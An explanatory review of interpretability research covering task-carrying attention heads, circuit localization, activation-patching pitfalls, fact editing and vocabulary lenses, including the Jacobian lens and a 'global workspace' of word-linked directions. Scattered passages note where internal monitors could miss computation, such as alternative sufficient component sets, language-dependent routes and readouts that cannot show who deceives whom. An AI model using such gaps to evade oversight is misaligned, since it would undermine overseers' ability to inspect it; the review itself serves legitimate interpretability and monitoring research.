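A few attention heads can carry a description of a whole task. The prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →" conveys the task of giving an antonym through examples alone. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes how researchers find the heads involved. They average each head's output over many such prompts and insert the average into a run on a prompt without a pattern, such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →". They then measure how much the probability of "Dirty" rises. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one prompt, so if a head's average makes "Dirty" more likely, that head probably carries what the prompts share, which is the task.

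In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of about ten top-ranked heads to get a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream, the model performed the task on prompts without examples. The heads are therefore close to sufficient for simple tasks of this kind. The experiment doesn't show that they are necessary, since other heads might carry the task information if these were blocked.

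Task information is even more concentrated in the bracket-matching transformers, where recovery jumps from 0 to 1 at the second layer's attention step. Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on simple English sentences with up to three prepositional phrases between the subject and the verb. Patching before the first layer had no effect, while patching after the second layer's attention fully restored the correct verb form. Blocking the single link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models. The fourth had the same architecture but presumably used another route. Both tasks depend on finding a single earlier token, and the models had only one head per layer, which left little room for a diffuse solution.

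In larger models, a route can be concentrated in a few layers but spread across many attention heads. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model scores it at a marker token placed in front of it. When they moved each name onto another option's description, a version they had fine-tuned still followed the name 67% of the time on a sample of 320 questions. Blocking attention from the markers to their own options' names in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16%, while accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90%. Yet no single head had an effect of more than 9 percentage points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. Ablating heads one at a time could therefore have missed this route.

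Khan and colleagues also examined two versions of the model that they had trained on examples with swapped names, so that it would follow the descriptions. These versions followed the name on only 11% and 16% of the questions, but the rate rose back to 56–58% when they blocked attention to the descriptions. Training had left the old route from the name in place and given the competing route from the descriptions more influence.

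Character counting looks like the opposite extreme. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked language models how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes at the word's last token could usually read the count with over 80% accuracy, and accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt. When the researchers patched attention heads, they found only mild restoration of less than 5%, scattered over many layers. (They also looked at some heads that restored 30% or more, but found no interpretable attention pattern in them.)

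This is weak evidence that models can perform a task by a diffuse route, because these models were right only about a third of the time with three possible answers, which is what guessing would give. Datta and colleagues patched only pairs of prompts where the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt, but in some of those pairs it probably did so by chance. Laya's name-reading is a better example of a working mechanism spread over many heads.

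### How many components carry one prediction

Attention heads and MLP blocks are fairly large units. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) instead counts individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels. Its main model has the GPT-2 Small design, with 12 layers that each contain 3,072 neurons and 768 attention channels, or 46,080 components in total. Each component adds a positive or negative amount to the logit of the predicted token.

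The number of components that matter depends greatly on whether one keeps or ignores the signs of their contributions. Suppose three components add 4, 3 and 3 to a logit, while 500 others add 0.1 each and another 500 subtract 0.1 each. The small contributions cancel, so the total is 10, and the three large ones are enough to reach 90% of it. If one ignores the signs, the total is 110, and reaching 90% takes 893 components. In Oskin's model, the median over 115 fairly confident predictions was 53 components with signs kept and 23,971 with signs ignored.

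The figure of 53 is for only this one of the study's eighteen models. On a separate set of prompts, the median was 74 for the same model, 80 for GPT-2, 146 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 250 for Gemma-3 1B, each still a tiny fraction of the model.

A signed count is only bookkeeping, since it leaves out thousands of contributions on the grounds that they cancel. Oskin therefore also intervened. Removing components in order of contribution changed the prediction after a median of 13. A search for the smallest sufficient set found a median of eight: with those eight active at the final position and all the others there set to zero, the model still produced the same token. Eight random components never achieved this, and the eight largest contributors did so in only 7% of cases. (The search failed on some predictions, and Oskin excluded the 12% for which the model needed no components at that position.)

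The eight components are only part of the route, however, because the model computed all the earlier positions normally, and attention channels in the set could draw on everything the full model had computed there. Other sets of components also work. When Oskin started the search from a random set, the resulting set typically had an overlap of 0.31 with the original, where 1 means identical sets, and a fifth of the pairs shared no components. As with the OR gate, a set can be sufficient without being necessary, so a monitor that covered only one of these sets could miss the others.

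### Whether the same components recur

The components that carry a prediction vary from one prediction to the next, which makes them harder to monitor than a fixed set of a few dozen would be. Over 1.5 million predictions, 86% of the components in Oskin's main model belonged at least once to the group that accounts for 90% of a prediction.

That count mixes all kinds of text, and a monitor might need to cover only one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much recurs within a task, using five models and six tasks such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each prompt, they took the 10% of components with the most influence on the answer as its circuit. They then identified the components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits, and ablated these to see which tasks suffered. They did this with two scoring methods, both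 of which estimate a component's influence without patching it separately, so most cells have two values:

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit made up of recurring components (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own recurring components instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | Far more |

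The heads and blocks that recur are mostly ones that every task uses, especially MLP blocks. They are stable places to put a monitor, but their activity is little help in identifying which task the model is performing. Neurons are much more specific, but nearly all the neurons in a circuit change from one prompt to the next. Ablating the few that do recur damaged most tasks more than ablating the recurring heads and blocks did, so a monitor on them would capture something relevant, but it would miss most of each prompt's circuit.

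Task information can also take different routes through the same components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the directions earlier components use to make a head attend to a particular token. Its main task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. In most cases, the signal that shifted a head's attention lay along a single direction, so each step in the route was extremely narrow.

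But different prompt formats produced different routes. GPT-2 Small relied on different signals depending on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M was sensitive to smaller changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues translated the task, the models used many of the same components, but the signals between them often differed by language. A probe for one direction could therefore work on English prompts and fail on the same request in another language. These are small models and the comparison covers one simple task, so it isn't clear how far these results apply to larger models.

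### Objections to patching results

Zhang and Nanda showed that patching results depend on the experimenter's choice of metric and type of corruption. The scoring method can matter even more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits that Li and Subramani's two methods produced for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. This may be partly because both methods only approximate what patching would show. The simplest approximations assume that the output changes in proportion to the activation, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) notes that patching often behaves this way but remains sensitive to nonlinear effects.

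Claims about which positions and which range of layers matter are fairly reliable, more so than lists of individual components. Park and Jo located factual recall in two models by causal tracing, by a gradient method and by setting groups of MLP blocks to zero. The layer profiles from the last two methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with those from causal tracing. Khan and colleagues chose which layers to block using two sets of questions and tested the choice on two others, where blocking those layers cut name-following from 75% to 19%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing on held-out prompts in this way, along with ablations and control patches of unrelated activations.

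Self-repair causes a different problem, because it can make necessary components look dispensable. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to the predicted token's logit, the logit fell by only 42–50% of what those components had been adding, because the remaining components received different input and so computed something different.

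Part of this self-repair may be arithmetic rather than compensation by other components. Removing components shortens the final vector, so the model's last rescaling step divides by a smaller number, which raises every logit. Comparing the predicted token's logit with the next-highest one removes this effect. Ablating components in groups also helps, because self-repair has limits. Removing the 128 largest contributors changed nearly every prediction in Oskin's model, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5%.

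The third objection concerns patches that replace only one direction of an activation. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that such a patch can make a bottleneck appear to exist by activating a dormant route. Suppose an activation includes two numbers, (x, y), which are (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted prompt. Later layers ignore x. They would respond to y, but y is 0 on both prompts, and the information that matters travels elsewhere.

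Patching x has no effect because nothing reads it, and patching y has no effect because its value is the same in both runs. But patching the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the output. The corrupted activation's coordinate along that direction changes from −1/√2 to 1/√2 while the other diagonal coordinate stays the same, so the activation becomes (0, 1) and y is now 1. The experimenter could conclude that the diagonal direction carries the information, although the model never used it that way. An automated search for the direction with the largest effect could easily find such a direction.

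Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of this illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the cases found in practice came from how the researchers had trained and evaluated their directions. In the example, at least, a simple check is to patch only y, the part of the direction that later layers read, which has no effect. Replacing the whole activation also avoids this mistake, because (−1, 0) becomes (1, 0), a value that occurs in normal use. The restored value can still fit badly with the rest of a corrupted prompt, which *From Approximation to Emergence* lists among the general pitfalls of patching.

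### Where a fact passes and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit a model. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix in an MLP block as a lookup table and changes it so that looking up a subject returns a new fact. For example, ROME could make a model answer that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Barcelona. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the average tracing results pointed to layer 6.

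Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts the success of such edits, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how much an edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer. If edits work better where the model stores the fact, the two should rise together. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

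Tracing had little variance left to explain in that comparison. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably came from that one layer. Hase and colleagues then tested four editing methods on five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these tests. That left much more variance to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the best results came from training the model to answer correctly despite the noise that causal tracing uses, a task that closely resembles tracing but has little practical use.

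Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. An edit at another layer can override what the model has accumulated, because all layers write to the same residual stream. The edit doesn't need to block the original route if its own contribution is strong enough. Tracing and editing thus answer different questions. Tracing can be right about where a fact passes in normal use and still not help someone choose a layer to edit, which is a warning for unlearning methods that rely on localization. (The experiments cover short English prompts and two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL.)

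Tracing seems more useful for choosing a position. Park and Jo edited three diffusion language models at different tokens. These models fill in a row of blanks over several steps, reading the text in both directions. Edits at the last subject token succeeded 91–96% of the time, compared with 62–68% at the first subject token. In one of the three models, DiffuGPT-m, tracing pointed to the first subject token instead, so tracing and editing results don't fully agree even on position.

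Park and Jo found that the rank correlation across layers between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts how well an edit of that fact will work. Park and Jo compared profiles averaged over many facts. Averaged profiles can peak at the same layers even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help predict which layer is best for editing it.

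An edit can fail even when it is made in the right place. LLaDA and Llama-3-8B share the same early site of recall, and one-token edits succeeded in 92% of cases in LLaDA and 98% in Llama. When the new answer was four tokens long, Llama's rate fell to 89% and LLaDA's to 27%. Park and Jo had fitted the LLaDA edits to a blank answer, and filling in the first correct token often disrupted the rest. By also fitting the edits to partly filled answers, they raised LLaDA's rate to 73% while editing the same layers.

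## Reading intermediate layers as words

Vocabulary lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. A person can read the list directly, without first choosing a property to look for. Activation patching can locate information that distinguishes two prompts, but it doesn't show what the model has computed there. A probe can show this, but only for a property chosen in advance.

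### Three lenses and three questions

All three lenses apply the model's own final steps (rescaling, the unembedding matrix W that scores every token, and softmax) to an activation hₖ from an earlier layer k. They differ in what they do to the activation before these steps.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does nothing first:

logit lens(hₖ) = softmax(W · norm(hₖ))

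Since layers only add to the residual stream, this is exactly what the model would predict if every layer after k added nothing.

Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It has a matrix Aₖ and a constant vector bₖ for each layer:

tuned lens(hₖ) = softmax(W · norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

Training usually starts with Aₖ as the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's real output p and the lens output q, as *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes. This divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is 0 when p and q are equal.

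Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at the AI company Anthropic. It uses derivatives instead of training. Suppose that raising the third value of hₖ by 0.01 raises the seventh value of the final vector by 0.02. The derivative is then 2. The Jacobian matrix contains this number for every pair of values. It depends on the prompt, on the position t of the activation and on the position t′ of the final vector, so the J-lens averages over all of these:

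Jₖ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t), over prompts and all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(hₖ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₖhₖ))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the derivatives across 1,000 128-token text sequences, although ten sequences were enough for their lens to beat the other two at finding intermediate concepts. Averaging is meant to capture what an activation generally makes the model likely to say and to remove effects specific to one context. The result is approximate because the lens multiplies the whole activation by derivatives, which describe only the effects of small changes.

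| Lens | Step before unembedding | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | What would the model say next if it stopped here? |
| Tuned | Linear map and constant, trained on final outputs | Judging from this activation, what will the model say next? |
| Jacobian | Average derivative of the final layer | Which words does this activation make more likely, now or later, on average? |

Each lens also links every word to a direction at layer k, and editing activations along those directions confirms that the two lenses measure different things. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it prompts such as "Q: France / A:" after examples that called for a capital. One edit pushes the last token's activation towards "Tokyo" to make the model give that answer. Across four tasks, this kind of edit worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6–8 onwards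 with the logit lens direction, but only from layers 22–30 with the J-lens direction. A second edit replaces "France" with "Japan" at the country's token and lets the model work out the capital. At layer 20, this worked in 73% of cases with the J-lens direction and 2% with the logit lens direction.

### The animal that spins webs

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall that it has eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues found it in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

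The article *J-Space* (2026) applies two of the lenses to a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in an open model, Gemma-3-4b-pt, which also has 34 layers:

| Layers | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 | "been", "not", "a" | |
| 21–24 | | "spiders", ranked first from layer 22 |
| 25 | | "legs", "claws" |
| After 26 | "spider", "legs" | |
| 29 | "eight" | |

The early words from the logit lens are all sensible continuations of "has", so it works reasonably well for predicting the next word. But it reveals little about the animal until much later than the J-lens does.

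A tuned lens would probably show "eight", or at least some number, on the full question well before the model works out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on a two-step question with the unstated intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

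### Why the logit lens fails early and the tuned lens skips ahead

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores a word along the direction that the unembedding matrix reads. Suppose layer 10 stores "spider" on the first axis, which the unembedding matrix reads as "the", and later layers move it to the second axis, which the matrix reads as "spider". The logit lens will show "the" at layer 10. The J-lens can correct for the move if later layers make it consistently across contexts.

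Real models seem to change their coordinates with depth. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that Belrose and colleagues found that activations in layers further apart varied along more different directions. They also found that the logit lens favoured some tokens regardless of the input, was unreliable in early layers and failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that early layers may hold information about token positions in directions orthogonal to everything the unembedding matrix reads. A ranking of words would not reveal that information, however well the coordinates matched.

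The tuned lens skips intermediate steps because its training penalises differences from the model's final output. Suppose a model works out "spider" on the way to answering "eight", and its final output gives "eight" a probability of 90%. A lens that correctly shows "spider" at an intermediate layer and gives "eight" only 1% has a KL divergence from the final output of at least 5.5 bits. A lens that misses "spider" but gives "eight" 50% can have a divergence as low as 0.5 bits. Training therefore favours any early information that correlates with the final output, even if the later layers don't use it.

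In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens had very little information for predicting the output. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix was effectively still the identity there, and that it predicted the output better than the logit lens because of the constant bₖ. Since bₖ is the same for every prompt, the improvement doesn't come from information in the particular activation.

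They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates, such as planned rhymes and steps in a calculation. The J-lens recovered the intermediates most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, including two-step questions. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. But the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst.

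### When answers become readable

Zahedi and colleagues traced two-step questions in more detail, using prompts like "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the state was among the J-lens's top five words from a median of layer 7, and among the logit lens's from layer 22. At the last token of the prompt, the J-lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of cases, at median layers 23 and 27 respectively. This order suggests that the model took two steps. For cities outside the United States, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, so the model may have memorised a direct link from city to capital.

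"Texas" is therefore readable in two places, but the model apparently looks up the capital using only the copy at "Dallas". When the researchers swapped the state for another one at the city's token, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the last token succeeded in at most 8%, and in the Dallas example it made the model answer "California" instead of a capital. The copy at the last token seems to be a word the model might output. A monitor reading that token would find the right word, but not the copy the lookup depends on.

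The first readable version of an answer is sometimes in another language. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Chris Wendler and colleagues that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing the target language. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked in Chinese for the antonym of "small". Both the logit lens and the J-lens showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and only then the Chinese character for "big". A lens can only list words from the vocabulary, so if the model stores a language-neutral idea of size, the nearest word may be English because most of its training text was. The English words therefore don't necessarily mean that the model translates everything into English first.

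Answers can also be readable before the model starts to explain them. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to think step by step on 400 questions and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They then checked whether a lens ranked the final answer first anywhere before the first word of the reasoning:

| Type of question | Logit lens | J-lens | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving one fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
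| Combining two facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The model seems to solve the ordering puzzles only while writing. For the other types, it often has the answer before it starts writing, but the study includes no edits to test whether the model uses this early answer or works it out again in the text.

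### Answers that late layers suppress

Some lens studies suggest that a model can reach the right answer in its middle layers and lose it in later ones. Ostrow and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Danny Halawi and colleagues in which false examples in the prompt worsened the model's predictions only after a critical layer.

Datta and colleagues make a stronger claim about the letter-counting task described earlier. They write that a few components in the last layers actively suppress the correct count. Their measure is a gap between two logit lens probabilities:

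gap = P(the answer the model ends up giving) − P(the correct count)

On about 100 questions that each model got wrong, the gap grew sharply in the final layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the second-to-last layer's MLP block added about 4 percentage points to the gap, the last layer's attention heads added 9, and its MLP block added 8. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the last MLP block produced almost the whole effect, adding 7.5 points. The pattern persisted in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions trained to follow instructions.

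These numbers don't show that the correct answer was ever ahead. The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers has to end up positive because the study selected cases where the model answered wrongly. The gap can also grow without any suppression of the correct answer. For example, a middle layer might give the wrong answer "1" a probability of 2% and the correct answer "2" a probability of 1%, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. If the final layer raises these to 50% and 25%, the gap grows from 1 to 25 percentage points, even though the correct answer has become 25 times as likely and the ratio between the two hasn't changed.

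The evidence that the model had the right count comes from probes at the word's last token, but the model may never have used the information they detected to form an answer. Patching gives some independent support for suppression, since restoring the clean activation of one head in Qwen's last layer made the answer worse, by 10–15% on the recovery scale. The study provides good evidence that late layers push these models towards stock answers, and weaker evidence that these layers override a correct answer the model had already reached.

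### What the Jacobian lens picks out

An average of many Jacobians doesn't have to resemble any one of them, so it isn't obvious what the J-lens measures. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the strength of a direction v in the lens is a product of three factors:

size of Jv = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The first factor, a, is the average size of the change in the final layer when one nudges the activation along v. The other two range from 0 to 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high if the change is similar at all later token positions, and context coherence, ρ_c, is high if it is similar across contexts. Effects that point in opposite directions cancel in the average. Here is an example with three directions, two contexts and two later positions:

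| Direction | Context 1 | Context 2 | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Alternates between positions | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses between contexts | 4, 4 | −4, −4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lens finds only the steady direction, even though each individual effect of the other two directions is twice as large. A document's overall topic is probably steady in this sense, while part of speech changes from token to token. The direction the lens links to a particular word is a mixture of such directions, each weighted by its strength and by how well its effect matches that word's row in the unembedding matrix.

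Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences from three hidden variables. They changed one factor at a time, such as how long the variables persisted. The J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order for each factor, except in one of the repeated training runs on lag coherence, and the results for context coherence were noisier. Because these are toy models on an easy task, the tests are better evidence for the mathematics than for what matters most in a large language model.

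The theory does fit an observation that Zahedi and colleagues made in Gemma. The J-lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranked the words in antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own tokens, and words with more dictionary senses ranked lower ("flat" has 24 senses, while "decorative" has one). A word with many senses affects the output differently in different contexts, so its effects partly cancel.

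A rival account treats the J-lens as a kind of regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider the best linear prediction of the average final-layer vector, over the present and later positions, from an activation h. If activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of that prediction:

average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

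Here f(h) is the average final vector and Cov is the covariance. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of the massive values described earlier. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A value is 0.5 or −0.5 98% of the time and 1,000 or −1,000 the other 2%, with each sign equally common. Later layers leave it unchanged between −1 and 1 and cap it outside that range. The average derivative is 0.98, while the best-fitting slope is about 0.001.

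Yan and colleagues derive the error that non-Gaussian activations cause, and found that it was largest in the early layers of Qwen3-8B. They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Most of these pairs involve either a position's effect on its own next token or one of a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. When they used only the strongest 20% of pairs, the lens showed the right intermediate concept in 18% more places on average. They describe the work as in progress.

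### What the lenses leave out

All three lenses can show only entries in the vocabulary, most of which are single words or pieces of words. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, "prompt injection" appears in the J-lens as "prompt" and "injection" separately, so the reader has to notice that they belong together. The same researchers have developed extensions for longer phrases. A concept with no short name may be spread thinly over many tokens and never reach the top of the list.

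The lists also don't record how concepts relate. If a prompt compares spiders with ants, a readout might contain "spider", "ant", "eight" and "six" without showing which number belongs to which animal. Similarly, a list with "user", "assistant" and "deceive" wouldn't show a monitor who is deceiving whom.

Some readouts make no sense, even in the middle layers where the J-lens usually works. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these readouts reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or real content that people fail to recognise. They also haven't measured how common such readouts are.

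In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either the early layers contain little that could be put into words, or they contain it in a form the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence for a real change in the model by feeding it blends of two country names. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the depth, where J-lens readouts start to make sense, the activation switched abruptly to one country or the other. They measured this without using the J-lens, so the boundary isn't just an artefact of the lens.

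But the results from Gemma suggest the lens also misses things. The model had to infer the state, yet it was readable at the city's token from layer 7 of 34. For antonyms and translations, J-lens swaps almost never worked, while copying the word's whole activation from another prompt changed the answer in 80–88% of cases. Those activations held information that the model later used, even though the J-lens showed formatting symbols for some of the same words at layer 12. An empty readout in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer carries nothing relevant.

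## A small set of word-linked directions that carries silent reasoning

The J-lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues edited these directions in several Claude models and found that many steps of silent reasoning, which the model never writes down, depend on them. Their result is the strongest current evidence that a language model can have a bottleneck made of directions. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which the brain shares a few items at a time among many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's functions with that theory and take no position on subjective experience.

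### Sparse sums of word directions

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 J-lens directions in a space of only a few thousand dimensions. Some weighted sum of them can reproduce almost any activation, so taken together they don't form a small subspace. Gurnee and colleagues get something small by limiting how many directions can take part at once:

J-space component of h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ, with every c ≥ 0 and n at most about 25

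Each v is a J-lens direction. A search algorithm picks the directions separately for each activation so that the sum is as close to h as possible. The J-space is the set of all such sums, and the remainder is the part of h that the sum doesn't reproduce.

In a two-dimensional example with n = 1, suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0), "web" has (0, 1) and "ant" has (−0.6, 0.8). The J-space is then three rays from the origin, even though the three directions span the whole plane. For the activation (2, 0.5), the nearest point on any ray is (2, 0), so the J-space component is two units of "spider" and the remainder is (0, 0.5).

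The same neurons carry content inside and outside the J-space, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. An engineer therefore has to isolate the J-space by computing which directions are active, rather than by picking out components.

### Swapping one concept for another

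To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same. They do this at every token position over a range of layers. On the question about the animal that spins webs, the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

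Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The replacement's answer became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps could also change a plan. Sonnet was about to end a line of verse with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" before Sonnet finished the line, it wrote "morning light" instead, changing the word before the rhyme too.

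Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. If the swap worked only because the "spider" direction partly overlapped with the direction for "8", the edit would change the answer directly, and both swaps should start working at the same depth.

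The same edit works for different questions. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Sonnet gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that all these questions draw on one shared representation, since editing a copy that served only one question would have left the other answers unchanged. That follows if separate copies would lie along different directions. But the researchers edited every token position, so they would also have changed any separate copies along the same direction. The result is good evidence for a shared format but doesn't show that the country passes through a single position.

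The swap worked less reliably across a wider range of concepts. The researchers tested countries, months, animals and number words with four questions for each category, which gave 192 trials. The swap succeeded in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It succeeded most often for countries and least often for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

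### Splitting a concept in two

The successful swaps don't show whether other directions that encode the same concept would work just as well. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part contained a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

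They used each part to change what the model said when they asked it to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. They also ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, with a separately built vector for each unstated intermediate concept:

| | Naming an item: replacement in the top five | Two-step question: replacement's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Swap with J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
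| Swap with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Swap with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Swap with the remainder, J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |
| J-space part's share of variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |

The naming test is the less surprising of the two, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the words a model says. The researchers also scaled all the edits in that test to the same size, although the J-space part of an unedited concept vector is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The 59% and 5% figures therefore compare the directions' effectiveness per unit of length, not how much each part contributes in normal use. The two-step test is less circular, because the model never says the intermediate concept.

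To test whether the remainder could affect the answer without going through the J-space, the researchers swapped the remainder and clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from the unedited run. Clamping cut the swap's success rate from 28% to 6%, which suggests that later layers had mostly been using the remainder to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. Most of the information about the concept lies outside the J-space, but it seems to affect the answer mainly through the J-space.

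Another reading is possible. If the edit changes China to France in the remainder, the clamped J-space still contains "China", which could override a weaker but independent signal from the remainder. Khan and colleagues found that kind of competition in Laya, where an old route took over again once they blocked the stronger one. The ablation experiments described below help check this, because they remove concepts from the J-space instead of holding the original ones there.

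### Layers, capacity and broadcast

The J-space seems to carry silent reasoning only in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the depth in Sonnet 4.5. Several statistics change near the lower boundary. For example, readouts concentrate on a few words, and the top word starts to stay the same from one token to the next. In the last layers, the readouts switch to the word the model is about to output. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers between these boundaries the "workspace," but they admit they drew the upper boundary partly after the fact and have no principled definition of where it should be.

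To estimate capacity, they added J-lens directions to the sum until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The median was about 25 directions per position in the workspace layers. Together, these explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activation's variance than the same number of random directions did.

Those 25 directions don't correspond to 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens readouts at any comma contained only about six of the words it had read across all workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer. When all the words were animals, the readouts soon contained nearly the whole list of 80, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. The model apparently represented the category through many of its members. After the list changed from animals to colours, the animals mostly disappeared from the readouts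 within a few words.

If many parts of the model use the J-space, their weights should respond strongly to it. For each J-lens direction, Gurnee and colleagues measured the size of the next MLP block's output and compared it with the output for random directions. The ratio was near 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the workspace layers and fell again at the end. For the directions that individual MLP neurons write to, it stayed near 1 throughout. (They fed each direction in by itself, so the response could differ in a real activation with many directions present.)

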